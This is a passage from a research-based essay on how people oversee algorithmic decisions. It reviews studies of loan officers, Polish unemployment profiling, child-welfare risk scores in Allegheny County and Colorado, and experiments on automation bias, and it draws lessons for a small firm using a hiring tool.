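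This observational study covers only approved loans, so it can't show whether the officers were right to refuse anyone. Soft information may also have been easier to find for applicants who were good risks anyway. Still, the distinction between knowing about an applicant and having a personal connection to them is useful for a small firm, where the same relationship can provide both. A shop manager may know that a regular customer's income dips every January and recovers in March, but may also like the customer and not want to say no.

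Without useful extra knowledge, people tend to do worse than a good model. In *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025), a randomised experiment in car lending, automated decisions produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human ones. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on riskier and more complex ones. The lender was one of the ten largest in its field, according to the paper's slides. The experiment compared human decisions with automated ones and didn't test whether people could correct the machine, but it weakens the common assumption that complicated cases should go to a person. Complexity makes a case harder for the person too, unless it comes from something the person can find out.

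In a field experiment by Tian Lu, an information systems researcher, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question AI recommendations (ASU News, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026). The encouragement probably made them examine the applications more closely, since objecting more often would not by itself have improved their decisions.

### How much does the clerk need to know?

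In German banks, front-desk staff often have the private information, but someone else has the authority to use it. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a case study by the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes a traffic-light system. Green means approval, red means refusal, and yellow sends the application to a risk analyst, usually someone with years of experience. Front-desk staff advise customers and can pass a case on, but they can't change a green or red result.

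One adviser recalled parents on parental leave whose current income made a mortgage look impossible. The drop in income was temporary, and a caseworker said the situation was understandable and told the adviser to process the application manually. Analysts can also consider other security, such as property, that the standard assessment misses.

HIIG calls human judgement indispensable in such cases, but the study rests on interviews and reports no repayment data, so it shows that staff have relevant information but not that their overrides lead to good outcomes. Most of the systems also used fixed if-then rules instead of models that learn from data, and staff can easily correct for a rule that ignores parental leave. Some employees didn't know which kind of system they were using, which HIIG warns can lead them to accept its recommendations uncritically or question them too much.

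A calculation shows why it makes sense to send borderline cases to a person. Suppose a loan earns the bank €800 if the customer repays and costs it €6,000 if the customer defaults. Lending pays only if the odds of default are below 800 to 6,000, a chance of about 12%.

Suppose the model puts an applicant's chance of default at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and recommends refusal, but the clerk knows a relevant fact that the model doesn't. To justify an override, that fact must be at least 1.9 times as common among similar applicants who repay as among those who default, because 7.5 divided by 4 is about 1.9. A temporary fall in income might well meet that standard. If the model had put the chance of default at 50%, the fact would have to be 7.5 times as common, and few facts a clerk learns from meeting an applicant are such strong evidence.

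The fact must also be one that the model hasn't already used. If the score already allows for parental leave, a clerk who adjusts for it again is counting it twice. She can't inspect the model, but she can ask the provider whether the score takes the leave into account, which requires no statistics. As models draw on more data, their scores will more often include such facts already, as they apparently did for the suppliers' customers with social media accounts.

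### Learning whether the override was right

Private information is useful only if the person using it judges its importance correctly. A clerk may be right that a customer's income will recover and still overestimate how much that improves the odds of repayment. She could learn to correct this over time from repayment records. The bank staff in the Joint Research Centre's workshops asked for this kind of feedback. Trade creditors get it quickly, because customers' bills fall due within weeks and suppliers update their payment records every month.

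None of these studies isolated the effect of such feedback, but two came close. In July 2024, the Chinese lender began explicitly counting defaults on an officer's loans from the previous 12 months in performance reviews. Afterwards, soft information added more to profits and personal connections did less harm. However, complexity and fatigue did more harm, perhaps because the officers had more to think about.

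The other is a randomised trial, *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (2013) by Paravisini and Schoar, at a bank where committees used soft information to judge small-business loans. Giving the committees a credit score made them more productive and lending more profitable. Members also put in more effort when they only expected a score to arrive later, which suggests the score worked partly by giving them a reason to use what they already knew. The trial tested how a score affects human judgement, so it doesn't show that people could have improved on the score.

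A clerk who learns about defaults but never about wrongful refusals may become too cautious and stop making the overrides that help people like the parents on leave. A shop manager who arranges credit through an outside finance company may not even learn about defaults, because customers repay the finance company directly.

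## What do welfare caseworkers do with risk scores and profiles?

Some welfare agencies have let researchers compare staff decisions with a computer's advice, and in two well-documented cases staff overrode that advice at very different rates. Counsellors in Polish labour offices could change the category that a computer gave an unemployed person, but did so in fewer than one case in 100. Staff on a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, went against their tool's strongest advice about a third of the time, and somewhat more often when a fault had made that advice wrong.

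### Six changes in a thousand cases

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish labour offices had to sort all unemployed people by their supposed chances of finding work. A counsellor interviewed each person using an on-screen form with 24 questions. The computer filled in eight answers from registration data such as age, education and time out of work, and the counsellor picked the rest from fixed lists.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain the scoring in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* The ministry kept it secret until a campaign group won a court case. Each answer added between 0 and 8 points, and more points meant poorer prospects. Up to 22 points put a person in profile I, 23 to 59 in profile II, and 60 or more in profile III. Registering mainly to get health insurance added four points, thinking the office should find them a job added seven, and being a woman added one. The tool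 used no machine learning. Civil servants wrote most of the questionnaire, and a statistician later revised it slightly.

People in profile II could apply for the widest range of training, subsidised jobs and other help. Those in profile III, about a third of the unemployed, lost access to most of it, though they kept free health insurance without having to look for work.

Counsellors could change the result but did so in 0.58% of cases, according to ministry figures cited in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska. Many clearly knew about the option, since 49.3% of counsellors had used it at least once. Each counsellor had 234 unemployed people on average, so a rate of 0.58% means one or two changes per counsellor if everyone went through the process once.

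AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* treats the low rate as a sign that a tool meant only to make suggestions can greatly influence the final decision. That is plausible, although there is no agreed way to check whether a profile is right. If the questionnaire assigned the wrong profile to at least 10% of people, counsellors could have corrected at most about 6% of its mistakes.

### Why counsellors left the result alone

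To change a profile, the counsellor had to type a justification that the ministry could later inspect. The software also displayed a warning that the system registered every change. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska give the time needed and the prospect of ministerial control as reasons for the staff's reluctance to change profiles.

Counsellors also had little time to form a different view. In December 2014, the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes. The following year, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less, which left about 15 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. One short-staffed office saw 60 to 70 people a day.

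The ministry's manual also defined the power to change a profile narrowly, as something counsellors could use if they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and answers. This encouraged them to look for claimants who were gaming the form rather than for mistakes in the form itself.

Counsellors may also have left results alone because they believed the tool was objective, but this explanation is less certain. Policy-makers justified the scheme by describing the score as objective and the judgement of frontline staff as subjective, but counsellors did not give this as a reason for leaving results alone. They accepted nearly all of the results even though, according to *Profiling help for an unemployed person*, local staff criticised the scheme for limiting the help they could offer.

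The override rate also doesn't count much of what counsellors did, because they could influence a profile through the answers they entered. The form listed 22 possible obstacles to finding work, but not homelessness or a criminal record. For homeless people, one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if the main problem seemed to be lack of an address, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" if it seemed to be hygiene. Another asked further questions to see whether a listed obstacle, such as poor health, also applied. Some homeless people went into profile III regardless of their score because their counsellor made sure of it.

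These adjustments may have come from kindness, carelessness or prejudice. The unemployed person couldn't check the list of answers, which counsellors had instructions to hide, and couldn't appeal against the profile. The process depended on human judgement, but an auditor looking only at the log of changed profiles would have found almost no sign of it.

A newer study of the Polish scheme, *How context matters* (2025), criticises earlier research for focusing on the mental limitations that make people rely too much on machines. It groups the influences on frontline oversight under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The Polish evidence supports this broader view. A counsellor with five minutes, a queue outside and a warning on the screen has good reasons to accept a result even without especially trusting computers.

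These counsellors were closer to generalist staff than the other public employees in this section. They knew about jobs and benefits, but profiling was just one of their many tasks and required no knowledge of statistics. The OECD reports that Polish labour offices have since lost specialised staff who work directly with clients, while the remaining employees do more administrative work.

### How the scheme ended

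Lawyers and auditors ended the scheme. Poland's human rights commissioner challenged it in 2016. The Constitutional Tribunal's June 2018 judgment, *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r., sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018), struck down the provision that had let a minister settle the details of profiling by regulation, but kept it in force for another 12 months. It also found that the constitution did not require a separate appeal against a profile.

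The Supreme Audit Office also called the exclusion of people in profile III discriminatory. *Profiling help for an unemployed person* dates the end of the scheme to June 2019, which fits the Tribunal's deadline, although AlgorithmWatch gives December. The Tribunal based its ruling on who may write the rules for using personal data, so it did not have to establish whether the profiles were accurate or whether the counsellors' checks worked.

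### How Allegheny County's score works

When someone calls Allegheny County's hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate the family. The screener hears the caller's concerns and can look up the family's history in the county's records. Since August 2016, most calls have also come with a score from 1 to 20.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the tool produces the risk score. One model estimates the chance that the county will place a child outside the home, and another estimates the chance of a further report about the child. The tool converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20, each covering a twentieth of cases. It then shows the screener the highest score from either model for any child in the report.

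Suppose a call concerns two siblings. The placement model gives them 12 and 9, and the model for further reports gives them 15 and 17. The screener sees the highest score, 17. If either child has a placement score of 18 or more, the call is also labeled "mandatory screen-in". The agency uses "screen in" to mean opening an investigation. Despite the label, the screener can decide against investigating if a supervisor approves. A call can show a 20 without the label if that score comes only from the model for further reports.

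The tool changed which families the county investigated, but the overall share of calls investigated stayed at about 45%. Among calls that met the criterion for the label, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards.

### When the scores were wrong

After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so screeners had seen some scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what the staff had done. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate, because screeners had no choice about those.

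Staff investigated 66% of the calls that carried the mandatory label and 57% of those that carried it only because of the fault. They therefore overrode the label more often when it was wrong, but they still investigated more than half of the families that the tool had wrongly singled out.

Screeners did much better when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Calls that should have had the mandatory label were about as likely to lead to an investigation whatever score appeared on the screen, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

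Later investigations support the screeners' judgement. When social workers visited families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the model should have produced, though even a correctly calculated score could misjudge a family. Screeners could also reach a sensible decision without noticing anything odd about a score, by listening to the caller, reading the records and giving the score little weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have detected the fault if the screen had shown the values behind each score. Staff limited the damage in individual cases but didn't identify the systematic error that caused it.

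The researchers think it helped that screeners could see the correct information in the county's records, had time to look at it, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool arrived. The study leaves open whether people who had only ever worked with the score would do as well.

### Did the screeners make decisions fairer?

Cheng and colleagues published *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* in 2022. After the county sent a better dataset, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) redid the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The new figures cover the calls on which screeners had a choice.

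| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The paper's title refers to the difference between the last two rows. Staff kept most of the tool's racial disparity out of their decisions, but the racial gap in those decisions was hardly smaller than before the county introduced the tool. Adding the score would have done very little to improve racial balance at an agency that already had the screeners.

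The hypothetical row also depends on the cut-off. It counts every child the tool classed as high risk as investigated, which is 58% of all children and considerably more than the staff investigated. A much stricter rule, covering only calls with the mandatory label, would include 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children. That gap of 11.7 points is still wider than the staff's, so the choice of cut-off doesn't seem to explain the main finding.

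The comparison of accuracy is far less stable. With the original data, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the staff for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4% and the staff for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think they can say which was more accurate. They also question the test because it measures how well staff predicted the outcomes the tool was built to predict, which the staff were not trying to do. An investigation can also change what happens to a child, so the outcome depends partly on the decision to investigate.

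Human discretion doesn't always narrow racial gaps. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Alex Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where the racial gap in detention grew after judges began to receive risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more often. Judges also overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black, which resembles selective adherence.

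### A randomised trial with children's health as the outcome

Neither Allegheny study could show whether children were safer as a result, but a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties came closer. *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026; unrelated to the hiring study with a similar title) followed 4,681 children reported to the county between November 2020 and March 2022. Staff could see a score from 1 to 20 for a random half of households and no score for the rest.

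The score predicted whether the county would move a child into foster care within two years. The chance was 48% at the top score of 20, 14% at 15, and below 0.5% at 1. The model was trained on about 500,000 past records. Given one child who later went into care and one who didn't, it ranked the first higher about 76% of the time. It relied mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and did not use the new allegation.

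About five social workers, including at least one supervisor, discussed each report. They read the whole allegation aloud before looking at the score, which they were free to ignore. They kept talking until they all agreed. They knew what kind of information the model used, but it gave no explanations for individual scores.

Grimon and Mills then used statewide hospital records to see what happened to the children. Their main measure combined six kinds of visit associated with abuse or neglect, such as injuries, emergency admissions and exposure to drugs. It was 0.05 standard deviations lower when staff had the score, a small but statistically significant difference. Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, though that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. When staff who should have had the score temporarily couldn't see it, children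 did no better than those in the comparison group, which suggests that seeing the score mattered.

Staff achieved this without obviously following the score. They investigated about 30% of reports with or without it, and children with high scores were no more likely to be investigated than before. Someone who treated every high score as a recommendation to investigate would have calculated a very high override rate and might have concluded that staff were ignoring the tool.

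Seeing the score changed which children staff chose to investigate at each level of risk. Among the families that staff decided not to investigate, children later had fewer worrying hospital visits if the staff had seen the score. Among those they did investigate, the share in which investigators found injuries rose from 6% to about 11%. Teams with the score also mentioned family structure and recent changes more often in their notes. Grimon and Mills think that the score saved staff the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on whether the new allegation changed their view of the family. That is a reasonable reading of the notes, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that outcomes improved.

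Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. This is compatible with the car-lending experiment, in which people did worse than automation on complex loans. That experiment compared people against automation, while this one compared people who had a score with people who didn't.

The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, because that would have been unlawful. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how the tool might have performed alone, using assumptions that favoured it. Under realistic assumptions, staff with the score did slightly better than the tool alone, but the difference could be due to chance. There is therefore good evidence that the score helped staff, but only suggestive evidence that staff using it made better decisions than the tool would have made alone.

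The trial also found that the score reduced investigations of low-risk Black children, whom staff had previously investigated much more often than other low-risk children. Only 170 Black children took part, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23, so the size of that effect is very uncertain.

### What helped staff catch errors

| | Polish labour offices | Allegheny hotline | Colorado teams |
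|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers | Employment counsellors, fairly close to generalists | Trained call screeners | Social workers in teams of about five |
| Tool's output | A category that determined access to help | A risk score, with a label for some high-risk calls | A risk score |
| What the tool didn't know | Whatever the fixed answers left out | What the caller said | What the caller said |
| Time | About five minutes per interview | Enough to consult other records | At least 15 minutes for a quarter of cases |
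| Needed to depart from the tool | A written justification, open to ministry inspection | A supervisor's approval for labelled calls | The team's agreement |

The 34% override rate in Allegheny County and the 0.58% rate in Poland aren't strictly comparable. The Allegheny rate covers only calls with the mandatory label, and a screener can agree that a family is at high risk but still see no grounds for another investigation. In Poland, changing the profile meant rejecting the tool's whole output. Still, the difference is so large that working conditions probably explain part of it.

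Formal authority to override the tool doesn't explain much, since a Polish counsellor could change a profile without anyone's permission, while an Allegheny screener needed a supervisor's approval for exactly the departures that De-Arteaga and colleagues counted. What happened when someone used that authority probably mattered more. A screener could discuss the case with a supervisor who knew the work, whereas a counsellor had to write an explanation for a distant ministry that had promoted the tool as more objective than its staff.

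Independent information seems even more important. The screeners and social workers in the American agencies had an allegation that the models had never processed, and they could look up the family's history themselves. The Polish counsellors had mostly typed in the answers the score was based on. Unless they had learned something that didn't fit the form, they had little reason to expect a different result.

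Professional knowledge helped people use that information. The American staff didn't understand the models technically, but they knew which allegations were urgent and what an investigation could achieve. At the end of the Colorado trial, supervisors correctly remembered that the score summarised a family's history and not every kind of risk. Someone with no training in statistics could learn that much about a model.

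The effect of discussion is harder to assess because teams made all the decisions in the Colorado trial, so there is no comparison with people working alone. Larger teams did not reduce harm detectably more than smaller ones, although their decisions were more equal across groups on some measures.

All three tools were simple compared with current AI. Tuite (2026), in *Digital Welfare & the Limits of Human Oversight*, describes employment services as increasingly turning to language models. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on automation in welfare, lists chatbots built on them among the systems now in use and notes that caseworkers must keep adjusting their work to new tools. Published override rates for these newer systems are hard to find. A language model that reads the whole file would leave staff with less to add, as happens with credit scores that draw on more data.

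### What carries over to a firm of 20 people

The office manager at the heating company could copy the most useful feature of the American agencies at almost no cost. She needs to know what information her hiring tool doesn't use. If it uses only CVs, a phone call, a work sample or a conversation with a former employer gives her independent information. If she only rereads the CV, she may still notice a mistake such as the job title in Portuguese, but she is mostly repeating the tool's work.

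The Polish experience is a warning about record-keeping. Colorado's rules give an employer good reason to document how it reached a decision. But if the owner asks for a written explanation only when the office manager departs from the tool's ranking, agreeing with it becomes the easy choice. Asking for one line about every applicant the manager seriously considers, whether or not she follows the tool, would make the two choices similar in effort. Keeping the original scores would also be wise. Without them, the manager could adjust the inputs until the tool gave the answer she wanted, as some Polish counsellors did, and the record would show perfect agreement.

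Time is short in both settings. She might give each file five minutes, about as long as a Polish counsellor had for an interview.

Small firms would find it harder to copy the American agencies' other advantages. Agency staff made these decisions every working day, while the office manager recruits only once or twice a year. About 170 people took part in the Colorado meetings. The office manager can ask the owner for a second opinion, but the owner may know no more about recruitment than she does. If she started the job after the firm bought the tool, she may never have drawn up a shortlist without a score, so she would lack the experience that seems to have protected the Allegheny screeners.

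A small firm also has nobody to find the errors that its staff miss. Allegheny County disclosed the fault in its tool and gave researchers its records. Even then, better data on 35,697 children reversed the finding about whether people or the tool were more accurate, so a firm with 60 applicants could not settle that question itself. In Poland, journalists, campaigners, auditors and judges examined a scheme that counsellors had kept applying. A private hiring tool may never get that scrutiny.

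## Why do overseers accept wrong advice and reject right advice?

The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study overrode about 15% of the recommendations from an AI that was almost never wrong, while Polish counsellors accepted nearly everything a crude points system produced. Saying that the recruiters trusted the machine too little and the counsellors too much describes their behaviour without explaining it. Experiments point to several causes, and more than one can affect the same person on the same day.

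### Accepting advice without checking it

Much of the early research on automation bias concerned flying. Skitka's *Automation*, a late-1990s report for NASA, distinguishes omission errors from commission errors. A person makes an omission error by missing a problem that the automated aid failed to flag, and a commission error by following a wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it. The heating company's office manager makes an omission error if the tool ranks a good applicant 40th and she never opens his file. She makes a commission error if the tool marks an applicant down for "short time in last role" and she drops him, although his CV shows that the job was a fixed six-month contract.

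Skitka had 80 undergraduates keep a moving target centred with a joystick in a simple flight simulation while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced when a gauge or the map needed a response. Out of 100 such events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. These students knew the aid could fail and that the gauges and map never did.

The aid raised the share of events that students responded to correctly from about 84% to 89%, but it also caused errors that students hardly ever made without it. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.2 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions.

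The students in the simulator who followed wrong instructions might have looked at the gauges and believed the aid anyway, or they might not have looked. Skitka investigated this with written scenarios that showed people both sources. In one, 70 students imagined being a pilot whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. They were told how reliable each source was, and they mostly chose the more reliable one, with no overall preference for the computer. This suggests that the students in the simulator hadn't looked. The evidence is indirect, because choosing on paper is much easier than steering and watching gauges at the same time.

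Dell'Acqua's model of effort showed that skipping checks can be a sensible response to a good tool. But Skitka also found that students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges missed more events. Looking at the evidence isn't always enough, either. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) found that incorrect AI support affected how participants judged defendants in two simulated experiments.

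### Following advice that matches an opinion

In three experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked participants to assess teachers using a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Members of the public in the first two experiments and 1,345 civil servants in the third followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert. The researchers therefore found no automation bias, but their test was narrower than Skitka's because it could not detect whether people followed both kinds of advice too readily.

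The second experiment did find selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, whether from an algorithm or a person, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The civil servants showed no such pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, had recently made them more alert to the danger.

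Professionals can still favour advice that agrees with their judgement. *‘Just like I thought’* tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch police officers, who trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not affect the officers' trust.

An overseer who judges advice by whether she agrees with it can accept wrong advice that matches her view and reject right advice that doesn't. Agreement is a good reason for more confidence when the two judgments are independent, but a hiring model trained on past recruiters' choices may share the office manager's assumptions. If both undervalue people with career breaks, their agreement is no evidence that the ranking is right.

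Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, measured how far a model's estimate moved people:

Influence = (*p* − *b*) / (*r* − *b*)

Here *p* is a participant's estimate of a defendant's risk, *b* is the average estimate of people who never saw the model, and *r* is the model's estimate. If *b* is 30% and *r* is 50%, a participant who answers 45% has an influence score of 0.75. When *r* was higher than *b* and participants saw the model's estimate as a plain number, the average influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white ones. In this example, participants would on average estimate 40% for a Black defendant and about 32% for a white one. The model didn't use race, but participants could see each defendant's race.

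### Failing to recognise bad advice

The participants were online workers in the US, not judges or loan officers. In one task, 1,156 estimated the chance that a defendant released before trial would miss court or be arrested again. In the other, 732 estimated the chance that a borrower would default. Each assessed 40 real cases with known outcomes, and each estimate scored 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it didn't. An estimate of 20% scores 0.96 if the borrower repays and 0.36 if the borrower defaults.

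| | Bail task | Loan task |
|---|---|---|
| People without the model | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People who saw the model's estimate | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who saw the estimate and then learned each outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

*Average accuracy scores from Green and Chen. A perfect score is 1.*

Seeing the model's estimates improved participants' predictions, but they were still worse than the model's own. Participants also had little skill of their own to add. Answering 30% for every case would have scored about 0.78 in the bail task and 0.81 in the loan task, slightly more than participants scored with the model's help.

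Green and Chen then checked whether people relied on the model more when its estimates were better. They tested this for five ways of presenting the model in each of two tasks. Reliance rose with the quality of the estimate in one of the ten comparisons, fell in three and showed no clear relationship in six. More confident participants were never more accurate, and in two of the loan groups they were less accurate.

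This test was demanding because the researchers judged each estimate by what happened to one person. If a borrower defaulted, an estimated 20% chance of default counted as a bad estimate, even if nobody could have made a better one.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found a similar problem. They asked 292 participants, most of them students at a Zurich university, to predict how American school pupils had ranked in a maths test, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each participant received a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person, and 184 of them could change it. Those 184 changed 63% of the recommendations, but their changes made the predictions slightly worse. Their average error was 18.0 points, compared with 17.4 for participants who had to accept the recommendation.

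Participants were slightly less likely to adjust the recommendations with the largest errors (60%) than the rest (64%), and when they did adjust them, they made smaller changes. Yet participants who could adjust recommendations were more confident in their predictions than those who couldn't.

The pupils' profiles gave participants no information that the model lacked. Participants were probably no better than the model at predicting when a pupil who looked weak on paper would do very well in the test, which may be why they left such predictions unchanged. The experiment is therefore good evidence against expecting people to find errors by rechecking the model's inputs. It is weaker evidence about overseers who have independent information, such as the Allegheny screeners.

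### The cost of disagreeing

An overseer may follow a recommendation she suspects is wrong to avoid having to justify overriding it. If an AI system gives a loan clerk only a prediction, such as a 20% chance of default, she still has to decide whether to lend. But if it recommends refusing the loan and she lends anyway, someone may ask her why if the borrower defaults.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separated the effect of recommendations from that of predictions by studying bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright argues that this happens because a recommendation reduces judges' liability for mistakes. The results fit that explanation, but judges might also have treated the recommendation as a statement of official policy.

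Judges do seem to think about such pressures. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large US criminal courts and found that they used risk scores strategically to manage institutional tensions.

Unequal blame can discourage sound overrides. Suppose the heating company's owner would blame the office manager fully for a poor hire she made against the tool's advice, but only half as much for a poor hire that the tool recommended. To minimise blame, she should override only when she is more than two-thirds sure that the tool is wrong. If the blame were equal, more than half sure would be enough. Having to write an explanation for each override raises the threshold further, as it probably did for the Polish counsellors. A heavy workload has a similar effect, because agreeing takes seconds and finding grounds to disagree takes minutes.

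Making people accountable might seem to solve this, but the evidence is mixed:

- Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline-type automation on pilots and found that telling them they were accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, but conscientious pilots may simply do both.
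- In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task. Those whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but not if the researchers held them accountable.
- In a hiring experiment described in BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, emphasising that participants were responsible for the final decision didn't help.

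Some of the difference may come from what people are held accountable for. Having to explain how they checked a file gives people a reason to check it, but having to justify only their disagreements does not.

### Missing or misleading feedback

An overseer who never learns how her decisions turn out can't discover when to distrust the tool. Sele and Chugunova gave participants no feedback because real overseers often don't get it straight away. But Green and Chen found that immediate feedback can make matters worse.

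One group learned the outcome after every estimate. In both tasks, this group did worse than people who saw the model's estimates without learning outcomes, and in the bail task it did about as well as people with no model. Participants in the bail task gave the same estimate as the model in 43% of first cases, but in only about 26% of later ones. Many began to give extreme answers such as 0%. They seem to have reacted to yes-or-no outcomes by making yes-or-no predictions, although a default by a borrower with a 20% risk doesn't prove that the estimate should have been 100%.

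Another group made an estimate before seeing the model's. In both tasks, their initial estimates were better than those of people who never saw the model, apparently because they had learned from its earlier answers. This kind of learning brings people's judgments closer to the model's, so it can improve those judgments without showing people where the model is wrong.

The office manager would learn very little from single outcomes. Suppose her firm makes one hire a year and always takes the tool's top candidate. If 90% of those candidates are good hires, there is a 35% chance that ten in a row will work out. If only 80% are, the chance is still 11%, so after ten years of good hires she couldn't be confident which kind of tool she had.

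### When to expect deference and when to expect aversion

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it was better than the human alternative, according to Sele and Chugunova. People who hadn't seen its performance were indifferent or preferred the algorithm. In Sele and Chugunova's own experiment, participants chose an algorithm over an equally accurate person 66% of the time, and about 73% of the time when they could adjust the result.

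These findings conflict less than they seem to. People generally give their own opinion more weight than advice, so they may prefer a machine's advice to a stranger's and still prefer their own opinion to the machine's. Sele and Chugunova offered only a choice between two advisers, so people's preference for their own opinion could not affect that choice.

Together, the experiments suggest that overseers are more likely to defer to a tool when they are busy, have no opinion of their own, haven't seen it fail and would have to justify disagreeing. They are more likely to resist its advice when they have already formed a view or have seen it make an obvious mistake. No single study varied all these conditions, so their relative importance is unclear.

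Visible mistakes may also make people suspicious of the wrong things. After noticing the problem with the Portuguese job title, the office manager may start to doubt sound rankings while still accepting the effects of the career-break deduction.

### Does knowing the job protect an overseer?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk scores, offer a useful way to think about expertise. A model makes its prediction from recorded facts, *X*. A judge can use *X* as well as relevant facts that the data don't capture, *U*, but is also open to noise, *ε*, such as fatigue or a misleading impression of someone's manner:

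Model's prediction = *f*(*X*)

Judge's prediction = *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*)

Overriding the advice improves decisions when the extra facts a judge has help more than the noise in her judgment harms. Experience can help her recognise and interpret those facts, but it may also make her more confident in the noise.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The researchers had to estimate this because they could not see what detained defendants would have done if released. But in Dane County, judges' overrides improved on a simple points-based score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that risk scores have had at most modest effects on real court decisions, and that there is still little evidence about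 when judges' overrides help.

Medical studies show that bad advice also misleads experts. Dratsch and colleagues reported in 2023 that wrong computer suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, although less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow them. BrainFacts describes an experiment in which AI raised 40 clinicians' accuracy on knee scans from 87.2% to 96.4%. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias.

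The best evidence that experts can resist arbitrary advice comes from college admissions. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two similarly accurate models for a selective US university. Both models scored applicants from 1 to 10, and their scores differed for more than 70% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score admissions officers would see. Showing officers the more favourable score didn't meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two scores differed substantially.

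These officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university didn't use the score to reject anyone automatically. Because the officers didn't depend on the score, applicants were protected from the effects of an arbitrary choice of model. This doesn't show that the officers chose the right applicants, and their independence could also limit the benefit of a better score.

Expertise therefore seems to protect people more reliably from accepting wrong advice than from rejecting right advice. Knowing what a customer service assistant does should help the office manager interpret a reference or a work sample, but it won't help her decide how much weight to give a good feeling about an applicant.

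### Fluent advice from language models

In most of these experiments, the advice was a number, a category or a short instruction. A language model can also write a persuasive paragraph about an applicant, and there is still little direct evidence on how hiring or lending staff respond to such advice. Participants in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* often accepted a model's wrong suggestions, but they were answering test questions rather than assessing applicants.

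Repeated use may add to the problem. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, a Tech Policy Press commentary, reports research in which systems that gave direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time than systems that supported deliberation. When the systems later gave incorrect guidance, people who had come to rely on them were less able to detect even obvious errors. The commentary gives few details about the research, and the association alone can't show that direct answers caused the greater reliance.

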